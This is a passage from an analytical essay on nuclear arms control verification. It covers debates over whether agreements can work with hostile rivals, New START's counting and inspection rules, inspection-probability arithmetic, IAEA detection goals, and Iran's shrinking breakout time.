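In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) thinks the great powers are roughly in this position. He argues that both sides have to be open to an agreement in principle before anyone can work out how to enforce one, and at present they do not seem to be. The consequences of having no agreement do not alarm leaders. Their Cold War predecessors became frightened only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and nothing comparable has happened since relations worsened. Leaders also fear looking too keen. A Russian official who wanted nuclear talks, for instance, would face colleagues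 who preferred to save them as a bargaining chip for Ukraine.

Two authors at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, go much further. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that Americans wrongly assume their opponents share their goals. The United States wants stability in the sense of preserving the present international order. In his view, China and Russia want to replace that order because it leaves them in second place, and they are building up their forces to do so. He argues that they will therefore not agree to meaningful limits on the weapons they need to replace it.

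He supports this with a paradox from the strategist Colin Gray. Arms control is easy between countries that share political aims, but those countries do not need it. The United States does not need a treaty limiting British or French missiles. It needs treaties with its adversaries, but the hostility that creates the need also prevents agreement. Arms are a result of the conflict, so limiting them does not resolve it.

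Trachtenberg cites the ABM Treaty as a historical example. American officials took it as a sign that the Soviet Union also accepted mutual vulnerability and would have less reason to build large offensive forces. Instead, the Soviet Union went on to its greatest build-up of large missiles suited to attacking American forces. He also points to repeated Soviet and Russian violations. He thinks negotiating does harm even when it fails, because the United States tends to delay or cancel the weapons under discussion. He does not object to talks with Moscow and Beijing, as long as they do not become negotiations.

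Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, traces similar errors back through a century of American policy. She identifies five false beliefs:

- that economic liberalisation leads to peace;
- that the arms control process can improve political relations by itself;
- that American weapons programmes drive those of adversaries, who will stop if the United States does;
- that adversaries reason as Americans do;
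- that other states will comply, or that the United States can bring them back into compliance if they do not.

The last of these bears most directly on verification. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but she displaced 41,700. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was nearly 50 percent heavier than her official 10,000 tons. When questions came up about the *Bismarck*, the head of the Admiralty's plans division, who had helped negotiate the naval agreement with Germany, replied that Britain's main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". The Admiralty accepted the true figure only after the Soviet navy passed on its own estimate, 17 months after the ship sank.

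Dodge does not think better inspection would have helped much. Britain and France had almost unlimited access to Germany in the first years after the Treaty of Versailles, and she cites the disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who wrote that the inspection system did not fail but that nobody enforced it after 1925. She argues that democratic governments stake their reputations on the treaties they sign. They put off admitting a violation because they would have to tell voters that the treaty has failed and that the country must spend more on defence. Authoritarian governments see this and cheat when a limit becomes inconvenient. The technical details of verification therefore matter less to her than whether the other side's aims are hostile. She thinks a hostile state that builds up its forces should worry the United States even if it keeps to every limit.

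### How far the evidence supports them

The Admiralty seems not to have believed that the *Bismarck* weighed 41,700 tons, rather than 35,000, until after the ship was lost. Britain therefore seems to have had a detection problem as well as an enforcement problem. This is awkward for Dodge, who regards warships as comparatively hard to hide, which would make the case one of Britain failing to act on what it could see. It is also awkward for Coe and Vaynman, who count interwar limits on building large warships among those that states could check reliably by espionage.

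The Soviet build-up after 1972 is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and building more offensive missiles did not violate it. American officials who expected the treaty to restrain Soviet offensive forces were wrong about Soviet intentions. The episode is a good reason not to infer a state's aims from its signature on a treaty, but it does not show that the United States was unable to rely on the limit on missile defences.

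A list of violations also cannot show how often authoritarian states kept their limits, because it leaves out the cases in which they complied. The Soviet Union gave up its intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty, even though the United States later found Russia in violation of it.

Dodge's remedies fit oddly with the idea that hostile aims doom agreements. She wants a "red team" of sceptics to advise every American negotiation, and analysis of each opponent's political goals before talks begin. She also wants Congress to demand a list of likely violations and concrete consequences for each, and the United States to be able to produce more plutonium cores for warheads and to conduct a fully instrumented nuclear test within two years. Several of these measures would make a response to cheating quicker and more likely. If that could change what a hostile government decides to do, hostility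 alone does not determine whether it complies. Dodge leaves some room for this, since she limits her verdict that the United States is probably safer without treaties to arms control "as typically practiced to date". Trachtenberg leaves less, because he argues that China and Russia would refuse any limit worth having.

### Whether good relations must come first

Before either of them wrote, Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, had answered the claim that arms control has to wait for better relations. They argue that states have signed agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good. Each side needs to believe that the other sees some benefit in the deal, but does not have to trust it to comply. A state may see a benefit in avoiding one costly or risky part of a competition that it means to continue everywhere else.

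Their main example of an agreement reached when relations were tense is the INF Treaty. But Podvig and Woolf reported that most experts think relations had begun to improve before the negotiations did, and if they are right, Gray's paradox still holds. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which Egel and Vaynman cite for its unequal terms, seems a better example. Iran accepted a long list of restrictions from governments it distrusted, including the American one, because it wanted them to lift sanctions.

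They also cite the Treaty of Versailles to show that a state may accept very unequal terms when the alternative is worse. Germany signed, but according to Dodge it was already violating the treaty that day. A government that signs under duress has a reason to comply only while the duress lasts.

The two camps draw different lessons from the same record of cheating. The Soviet Union was in breach of the ABM Treaty and SALT II while it negotiated the INF Treaty and START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces. Dodge takes this to show that violators face no consequences. Egel and Vaynman take it as evidence that past cheating need not prevent new agreements. They add that an agreement can be worth keeping after a violation if it still supplies information. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory, helped the United States deal with Russian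 activity in Ukraine in 2014, at least four years after concerns about Russian compliance began. Both lessons could be right, because continuing to cooperate with a cheat may be worthwhile in each single case and still teach the cheat that violations have few consequences.

Egel and Vaynman acknowledge that two sides with a shared interest may still fail to agree on monitoring that reveals enough without revealing too much. Vaynman was still optimistic after New START expired, when the political climate was harder than in 2021. She told CFR that she thought nuclear arms control was "very possible" with both Russia and China, because competition is expensive and rivals sometimes notice that one part of it is bad for all of them.

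Hostility makes a new weapon more valuable, but it usually makes conflict more destructive too, so states gain more by avoiding it. Gray's paradox also leaves out this second effect. If, in the earlier calculation, worse relations raise the weapon's value from 7 to 8 and the surplus from avoiding conflict from 1 to 1.5, the detection chance that the monitor needs falls from 0.51 to about 0.42. With other numbers it would rise, so one cannot tell from hostility alone whether a deal is possible.

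China is the hard case for this because it has traditionally opposed nuclear agreements with the United States, but it has still found some forms of restraint or openness useful. ECFR reports that China has an agreement with Russia on notifying each other of missile launches, and that it voluntarily gave the United States and other countries advance notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The same commentary suggests that China might accept a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the old New START figure, because it is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has. Gray would call such a cap unimportant, and for now he would be right. The cap would begin to matter if China wanted more than 700, and by then the United States and Russia would need a way to count China's deployed missiles and bombers.

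## How verification works by counting what can be seen

To limit a weapon, two governments need some way to count it from outside, and they have usually limited what they could count. SALT I, the agreements of 1972, first capped American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The part on offensive weapons limited launchers, meaning the silos that hold land-based missiles and the launch tubes on submarines, but not warheads. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors at the time, and satellite photographs could not show how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone. But satellites could photograph silos, which take months to dig and never move, and submarines, which spend long periods in port.

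The limit had an obvious weakness. Both countries went on to multiply their warheads by putting several on each missile, without exceeding the agreed number of silos.

In SALT I, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, for instance by blinding a satellite, and not to impede them by deliberate concealment. New START repeated both promises in 2010. The ban on concealment makes some evidence easier to interpret. If a satellite photographs a large screen around a launcher at a test range, the screen might hide a forbidden missile or a legal one. Under New START, hiding a missile during a test was itself a breach, so the other side could object without knowing what was behind the screen or why anyone had put it up.

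The ban had exceptions for weather shelters and for the usual cover and concealment at missile bases. Mobile missiles depend on hiding to survive an attack, so a complete ban would have been hard to accept. At the bases, New START relied on inspectors instead.

### What New START counted

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, set three limits on strategic offensive arms and gave each side seven years to meet them.

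| Limit | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 700 | Deployed land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers |
| 1,550 | Warheads on those missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber |
| 800 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not |

Each government chose its own mix of forces within these numbers. A deployed missile was one in its launcher. Under START I, the 1991 treaty, a launcher counted as containing a missile whether or not it did. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, an American government fact sheet, says New START dropped that assumption and counted the missiles actually there. New START did not cap missiles in storage. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that stored missiles matter less when spare launchers are few, and that the two sides also banned systems for reloading launchers rapidly.

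The negotiators had to define a missile. A state that stores its missiles in stages could claim to own only parts, so the treaty counted the first stage as the whole missile. Some missiles travel in a tube called a launch canister. The treaty counted a canister as full from the time it left the plant that loaded it until its owner fired the missile or removed it for elimination, so nobody had to open the canister to check.

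New weapons began to count under the treaty at moments that an outsider had some chance of seeing. A land-based missile counted when it first left the factory, a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine entered the water, and a silo once builders had fitted its door and closed it. A bomber counted when its airframe first came out of the assembly building, so a half-built bomber still inside did not count, even though its owner knew about it.

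The treaty also restricted where missiles and launchers could be. Deployed land-based launchers had to be at missile bases. Stored missiles could be only at certain kinds of site, such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, and a journey between sites could take at most 30 days. These rules could prevent a lot of argument. If American intelligence had found a Russian long-range missile at an ordinary army depot, its location alone would have broken the rules, and officials would not have needed to work out whether it put Russia over the limit of 700 or what Russia wanted it for.

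### Declarations, serial numbers and notices

Satellites can find a silo but cannot identify the missile inside it. To learn what the other side had, each government started with the other's own account. The two governments exchanged a database of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and notified each other when the data changed. Self-reporting is cheap compared with inspections and extra satellites, as Vaynman notes, so it makes sense to use it to collect a complete account and then check that account with the costlier methods.

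The governments also exchanged scale drawings of the sites open to inspection. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* required these drawings to show the site's boundary, its road and rail entrances, and every structure, including underground ones, meant to hold weapons covered by the treaty. A government that wanted to leave out a building it no longer used for missiles had to say how it would alter the building so that a missile either would not fit inside or could not pass through the doors, and the other side had to agree to the new boundary.

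Under New START, every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, in effect a permanent serial number. The owner used its own technology to apply the identifier to the missile's first stage and repeated it on the canister. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that these numbers, together with notices of movements, helped inspectors account for every missile and bomber.

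If an owner copies one missile's identifying number onto another, one of the two missiles will not match the records. Suppose the database lists missile 4417 at a storage depot, and the owner puts the same number on an extra missile at a base. Inspectors who read 4417 at the base would see that the database places it at the depot. The owner could file a false notice that 4417 had moved to the base, but then the original missile would have no legitimate reason to be at the depot. In either case, inspectors would still have to come across the missile that doesn't match.

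### Counting warheads without seeing them

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Some took place at missile, submarine and air bases, where inspectors checked both deployed and stored weapons. Others took place at sites such as storage and repair facilities, where inspectors checked stored weapons and confirmed the owner's claims to have converted or eliminated weapons. Inspectors could also visit formerly declared sites to check for misuse.

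The inspecting team named its destination only after reaching the point of entry, and had four hours to do so. If it chose a base, the host had one hour to impose a freeze. From then on, no missile or container large enough to hold one could leave, and crews could not start adding or removing warheads. These rules left the host little time to correct a violation before the inspectors reached the site.

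To count the warheads on a missile in a silo, the two sides followed roughly these steps:

1. The inspectors chose a silo and compared a satellite-navigation reading with its declared coordinates. The two could differ by up to 12 seconds of latitude, or about 370 metres.
2. They watched the top of the silo, normally from no more than 50 metres away, as the door opened. If the host moved the missile's front section elsewhere, they followed the vehicle that carried it.
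3. The host prepared the front section in an enclosed space, out of their sight. The inspectors first checked that the space held no other warheads, and then watched or sealed the exits.
4. The host's crew could put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.
5. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes, at a distance of no more than five metres, to count the covered cones and compare the total with the number declared for that missile.
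6. The inspectors then looked around the space again, in case the crew had taken a reentry vehicle off and left it there.

Inspectors could count the reentry vehicles even though the covers hid their shape and surface. They did not have to confirm that each one contained a nuclear warhead, because the treaty counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead.

Other objects on the front section needed a different test. If the host said that such an object was not nuclear, it had to satisfy the inspectors of this, and it could choose to use a neutron detector. Plutonium emits neutrons, so an object containing it should produce a higher count than the surroundings do. The host's escort took two background readings at least 50 metres away and averaged them. If the average was B, the highest acceptable reading for the object was:

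B + 4√B

With a background of 100 counts, the cut-off is 100 + 4 × 10, or 140. Counts vary at random, and because the test compares one average of two readings with another, the typical chance difference is about the square root of the background count, or 10 counts here. A non-nuclear object would therefore go over the cut-off only about once in 30,000 tests. The detector was for objects that the host had declared non-nuclear. It measured nothing about the design of the real warheads nearby, and the host could shield it from their neutrons.

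Inspectors learned less under START I, which assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that they checked only that a missile carried no more than that number. A missile assigned eight warheads but carrying three would count as eight under START I and as three under New START. The New START rule gives a more accurate picture of the deployed force and rewards a government for removing warheads. However, the missile would still have five empty places that the government could later refill.

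### One warhead per bomber

New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the count was inexact by design. Inspectors could check how many nuclear weapons were on a bomber, but their finding did not change the count.

Counting one warhead per bomber was a convention that fell between two alternatives. A count of loaded weapons would have been near zero, because bombers in peacetime usually stand without nuclear weapons on board. A count based on capacity would have included weapons that the two sides might never load. The convention could differ greatly from the number of weapons actually on board. If a country has 60 deployed bombers, each able to carry 16 nuclear weapons, they count as 60 of its 1,550 permitted warheads and leave 1,490 for missiles. If it used its full missile allowance and loaded every bomber fully, it would have 2,450 weapons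 and still be within the limit.

New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* attacked the treaty on this ground. The treaty's supporters had advertised a cut of a third, but the article calculates that a side already near the bottom of the previous agreement's range would have to remove only about 150 weapons, less than 9 per cent. It adds that the treaty might not require any reduction, because of the bomber rule.

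The arithmetic is right, but the loophole is smaller than it looks, and bombers are a fairly safe choice if a treaty has to undercount something. The limits of 700 and 800 covered the bombers themselves, and satellites can count such large aircraft at known airfields, so the number of uncounted weapons could not grow without end. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

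Governments have not found a workable rule for some weapons. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, writes that attempts to limit nuclear systems with ranges below 500 kilometres failed, partly because nobody could verify whether aircraft of that range were carrying nuclear or conventional weapons. He thinks the problem is growing, because more long-range missiles can now carry either kind of warhead. Whether treaties limit a weapon has therefore depended on whether states can count it as well as on how much they fear it.

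### Hiding one missile

Each of New START's checks had gaps, but they were stronger together because a lie that one check missed tended to create a discrepancy that another could detect.

Suppose a government wants to have one more missile than it declares. The missile has to leave the factory, and a satellite may photograph it when it does. (The INF Treaty went further and stationed inspectors outside a missile plant.) If the government sends the required notice, the missile is added to the database and counted. If it doesn't, any picture of the missile on the road contradicts the record.

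The government then has to put the missile somewhere. At a declared base, inspectors may read a serial number that is missing from the database or belongs to another missile. An undeclared site has no inspectors, but any missile there is a violation, and one good photograph is enough to establish it. The government also has to move crews, equipment and eventually a warhead to the site without making it look like a missile base. For as long as it keeps the missile, it has to falsify its declaration and its record of movements and keep both consistent with satellite images.

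Suppose, for illustration, that satellites have a 50 per cent chance of exposing the missile in a given period, irregular notices a 40 per cent chance and inspections a 30 per cent chance. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. The government therefore has a 79 per cent chance of getting caught, compared with 50 per cent if satellites were the only check.

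The methods of detection are probably not independent. A government that digs a good tunnel may evade both satellites and inspectors, much as a government that has decided to deceive will stage several friendly gestures together. In the worst case, whatever evades the satellites also evades every other method, and the chance of detection is only 50 per cent.

The checks can also guide one another. Satellite operators can use a notice to decide where to look for a missile in transit, and a puzzling photograph of a declared base gives inspectors a reason to go there next.

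### The odds of a random inspection

Inspectors who have no such clue can choose sites at random. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, five of them hold something forbidden, and inspectors visit 18 different sites in a year. Suppose also that they always recognise a violation when they reach it. The first visit misses all five bad sites with a probability of 95/100. If it does, 94 of the 99 remaining sites are clean, and so on through 18 visits:

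95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × ... × 78/83 ≈ 0.36

The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore about 64 per cent. If only one site is in violation, the chance is 18 per cent. The table covers other cases and shows the effect of doubling the number of inspections.

| Sites in violation, out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one in 18 visits | In 36 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 36% |
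| 2 | 33% | 59% |
| 5 | 64% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% |

Random inspections are good at finding widespread cheating and poor at finding a single case. Missing a single case is less serious, since one extra missile at one site matters much less than extra missiles at ten, though how much uncertainty a state can accept depends on the weapon. Repeated inspections also raise the chance of finding a lone violation. If it stays at the same site and inspectors draw a new random sample of 18 sites each year, their chance of finding it within five years rises to about 63 per cent.

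The 18 per cent assumes that inspectors recognise every violation, which is optimistic. If they notice only four out of five, it falls to about 14 per cent. It would fall much further if the host could move a forbidden missile between the choice of a site and the inspectors' arrival, which the freeze on movements was meant to prevent.

The calculation also covers only the 100 declared sites. If the forbidden missiles are at an undeclared site, inspectors could visit all 100 and find nothing. New START let inspectors visit only sites that the host had declared, either currently or in the past. Any search for secret sites depended on satellites and other intelligence, and on noticing that a missile had left a factory and never appeared in the records. Inspections of declared sites helped this search indirectly, because a cheating state that could not safely use its existing bases had to build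 and supply a new one, which gave intelligence services more to find.

### The end of New START

American and Russian inspectors worked under these rules for about nine years. In the first year, American teams used nearly their full quota, carrying out 16 inspections in eleven months. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said that Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty still set limits for its last three years, but most of the means of checking them were gone.

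New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Fakti's *Reuters* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the news agency's reporting, adds that he wanted Washington not to upset the balance of deterrence, in particular by building up its missile defences. Trump called the idea good but gave no formal answer. He wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused to join.

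Talks seemed possible for a few weeks. American and Russian negotiators discussed arms control in Abu Dhabi as the treaty expired, and the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start negotiations quickly. When a report suggested that the two sides might observe the limits informally for six months, the Kremlin's spokesman said an extension could only be formal. Officials met again in Geneva on 23 February. But in August, six months after the treaty expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under current conditions.

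The Shenzhen summit in November did not change this. The three leaders set no date for their dialogue on nuclear risks, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no plans for arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force anyone to comply. The five original nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). As of December, there were no negotiations with Russia or China.

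Nothing has replaced New START's database, notices or inspections. The United States and Russia still photograph each other's bases, but the treaty's bans on concealment and on interfering with satellites have lapsed, so neither country can cite the treaty if the other hides a missile.

The Arms Control Association proposes that the five powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. Satellites could check much of the freeze, because new silos, submarines and bombers are hard to hide. The promise about warheads would be much harder to check, because a missile with three warheads looks the same from orbit as one with eight, and no American or Russian inspector has been close enough to count them since 2020.

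## How much detection is enough, how soon, and what follows a violation

If Russia moved a few hundred warheads from storage onto missiles with room for them, American satellites would probably miss it. The United States might be able to accept that risk, depending on what the extra warheads would change, how soon it found out and what it could do in response. No monitoring system detects everything, so a government that wants an agreement has to decide how much undetected activity it can tolerate.

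### Adequate and effective verification

In the 1970s, American governments called verification *adequate* if their intelligence agencies would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, in time for the United States to respond effectively. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all used this standard, according to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

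Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended the SALT II treaty by arguing that Soviet leaders would face a "double bind" if they considered cheating. Violations small enough to escape notice would gain them nothing of military importance and still carry a political risk, while the United States would detect any violations large enough to matter in time to act.

His argument works only if any violation large enough to matter is too large to escape notice, and whether that is true can depend on the weapon.

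The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, replacing the earlier standard of "adequate" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted treaties that would also make ambiguous situations less likely. SIPRI thought the new word was mostly symbolic, and later events partly support this view. When the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, explained that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, testimony by the agency's deputy director on the same treaty, gives nearly the same test. Both tests are close to what earlier administrations had called adequate. The monitoring had changed more than the standard, since SALT relied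 on satellites and the INF Treaty added inspectors.

### Fifty hidden warheads

To apply Nitze's test, a government first has to decide which violations are significant, meaning large enough to change the military balance or defeat the agreement's purpose. If a state secretly kept 50 warheads above New START's limit of 1,550, it would have about 3 per cent more than the treaty allowed. Its rival would still have up to 1,550 of its own, many on submarines that would survive an attack, so it could retaliate almost as well as before.

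Under a complete ban, the same 50 warheads would be the only ones that either side had. Their owner could threaten the rival's cities, and the rival could not respond in kind until it had built new weapons, whereas under the limit it could load stored warheads into empty places on its missiles. A ban therefore needs quicker detection as well as the closer monitoring that Coe and Vaynman described.

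SIPRI divides American opinion on these questions into schools. The "substantive" school cares only about violations that affect the military balance. The "legalistic" school objects to every breach, because any breach is evidence of bad faith and a small one may test the other side's resolve. SIPRI calls the most suspicious school "metaphysical" and quotes its motto, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The motto is true by definition, whether the Soviet Union had hidden a thousand missiles or none. Anyone who treats it as a reason for suspicion wants proof that no violation exists anywhere, which no monitoring system can provide.

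SIPRI prefers the substantive approach, mainly because looking for every minor breach requires far more monitoring and produces more false alarms. But the legalistic school is right that if nobody objects to small violations, a government may reasonably conclude that it can try a larger one. Dodge complained that this happened in the 1930s.

Even people who agree to count only significant violations may disagree about which ones qualify. Podvig and Woolf considered the Krasnoyarsk radar unsuitable for missile defence. But the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and gave missile-tracking radars and the SS-25 missile as the most serious examples. Part of this disagreement is about what nuclear weapons are for, which better sensors cannot settle. Someone who thinks they serve only to deter nuclear attack will see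 little danger in a modest Soviet lead, while someone who thinks a lead brings political influence will want to detect it early.

### The IAEA's quantities and deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has to put numbers on significance and timeliness. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian reactors and fuel plants to make weapons. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material at which making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, after allowing for losses in the process. It defines *conversion time* as the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

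The IAEA's 2001 glossary also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect the removal of a significant quantity. The table combines the two.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure chemical compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
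| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and *enrichment* raises that share. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched when it contains 20 per cent or more uranium-235.

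The detection goals are based on the conversion times. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, and a state needs months to extract the plutonium, so inspectors can visit less often. The agency may allow more time in countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material is declared. The goals in the table apply to all other countries.

Inspection intervals do not closely match conversion times for the most dangerous materials. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have bomb parts ten days later, and inspectors might not find out for almost three weeks after that. The agency's assumptions partly offset this gap. Its conversion times assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the process and finished the rest of the bomb. They also exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

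IAEA analysts list the technically plausible ways a country could acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material, and plan inspections to cover them. The agency's 2022 glossary specifies that this analysis involves no judgement about whether the country intends to use any of them.

### When a rival changes its mind

Kenneth Waltz, a founder of modern realist theory, worried that a rival's intentions "could be different tomorrow", as Charles Glaser summarized his view (quoted in Nelson 2018, *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*). Waltz concluded that states should watch one another's capabilities instead and, in Nelson's reading, avoid cutting their own.

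The second conclusion does not follow if cheating takes long enough. *Warning time* is the time between the detection of a violation and the moment it yields a usable capability. Let B be the time a rival needs to go from the decision to cheat to that capability, D the delay before anyone notices, and R the time the other side needs to respond. The agreement is safe against a change of mind if:

B − D ≥ R

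Suppose a rival would need twelve months to build a forbidden weapon, inspectors would notice within one month, and the other side could respond within six months. The warning time is eleven months, which leaves five to spare, so nobody has to predict whether the rival's sincere leaders will later turn hostile. If the rival needed only two months, the warning time would be one month, which may be too short to respond, and correctly predicting its leaders' plans would matter much more.

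Negotiators can increase B by limiting stocks and facilities, and reduce D with inspections. Each state can reduce its own R by keeping factories and plans ready. R also depends on the response the state plans to use. Aircraft can strike within weeks, but economic sanctions may take years to change a government's policy, so a state that relies on sanctions needs much more warning.

This reasoning assumes that somebody notices the work and that a government will act on the warning. If a rival completes the work at an undetected site, there is no warning time, however long the work took.

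### Iran's shrinking year

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 put this idea into practice. American negotiators wanted to keep Iran's *breakout time* at about a year. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb itself. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and its stock of enriched uranium. It also capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent (Infobae, *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán*, 2026), far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb.

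The cap mattered so much because most of the effort of enrichment comes early, when a plant is separating the uranium-235 from more than a hundred times as much uranium-238. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. The table applies the standard formula to the production of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent purity. Its last column shows how long this would take in a plant that needs a year when starting from natural uranium.

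| Starting material | Separative work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | about 5,400 units | 12 months |
| Uranium at 3.67% | about 1,500 units | 3 months |
| Uranium at 60% | about 60 units | 4 days |

These figures apply if the plant has enough starting material and its waste contains 0.3, 0.7 and 20 per cent uranium-235 respectively. Under the deal, Iran could not have completed the route in the second row, because it requires about 840 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent and Iran could keep only about 200.

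President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Iran, once at least a year away from producing enough material for a bomb, was now probably one or two weeks away. Inspectors had detected and reported Iran's progress over those five years, so other governments knew their warning time was shrinking, but none of their responses restored it to a year.

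In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The damage presumably made B longer. But Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since, so D no longer has any upper limit. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but Iran still refused access in late November. Its deputy foreign minister said the sites would stay closed until Iran's conditions were met and the war had ended permanently, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

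Before the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Under the 2001 goals, inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for about 17 months. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wrote that month that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but no inspector has visited it and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

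Nobody outside Iran can therefore calculate its breakout time with much confidence. In August the Israeli news site Ynet reported that experts thought Iran could make a bomb in less than a year. That may be right, but it depends on what survived. If the 60 per cent uranium is usable, a hidden plant with a twentieth of the capacity assumed in the table could enrich enough for one bomb in about twelve weeks. If Iran has no working centrifuges, it would first have to build some. Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful.

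### Three inspections or seven

The IAEA's figures depend on how much risk somebody chose to accept, even though they look like physics. The choice was more obvious in early 1963, when the superpowers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites, where they might also have learned military secrets. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept.

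Suppose seismographs record 100 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors recognise a test whenever they visit its site. Three random visits would give them a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would give them a 53 per cent chance.

The chance of detection a government needs depends on its purpose. SIPRI notes that a government that wants to be sure of catching a cheat might want a 90 per cent chance, while one that only wants to deter cheating might settle for 30. In the example, three visits nearly meet the lower standard, but seven still fall well short of the higher one. Better seismographs would help more than four extra visits if they reduced the unexplained tremors to 30, still including the ten tests. Three visits would then have a 72 per cent chance of catching at least one test.

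The two governments did not close the gap, and they also disagreed about other matters, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of verification, as Daley recounts it, describes how both camps in the American debate over a test ban used technical doubts. One doubt concerned *cavity decoupling*, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on the geology, how hard it would be to dig and seal the cavity, and what other traces the work would leave. Neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from the science alone. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining chance of evasion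 ruled out a treaty. Supporters emphasised the difficulties of cheating and the consequences of getting caught.

Governments have also demanded inspections that they expected the other side to refuse. During the SALT talks, Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, whom SIPRI quotes, thought Nixon must have known there was little or no chance the Soviet Union would accept.

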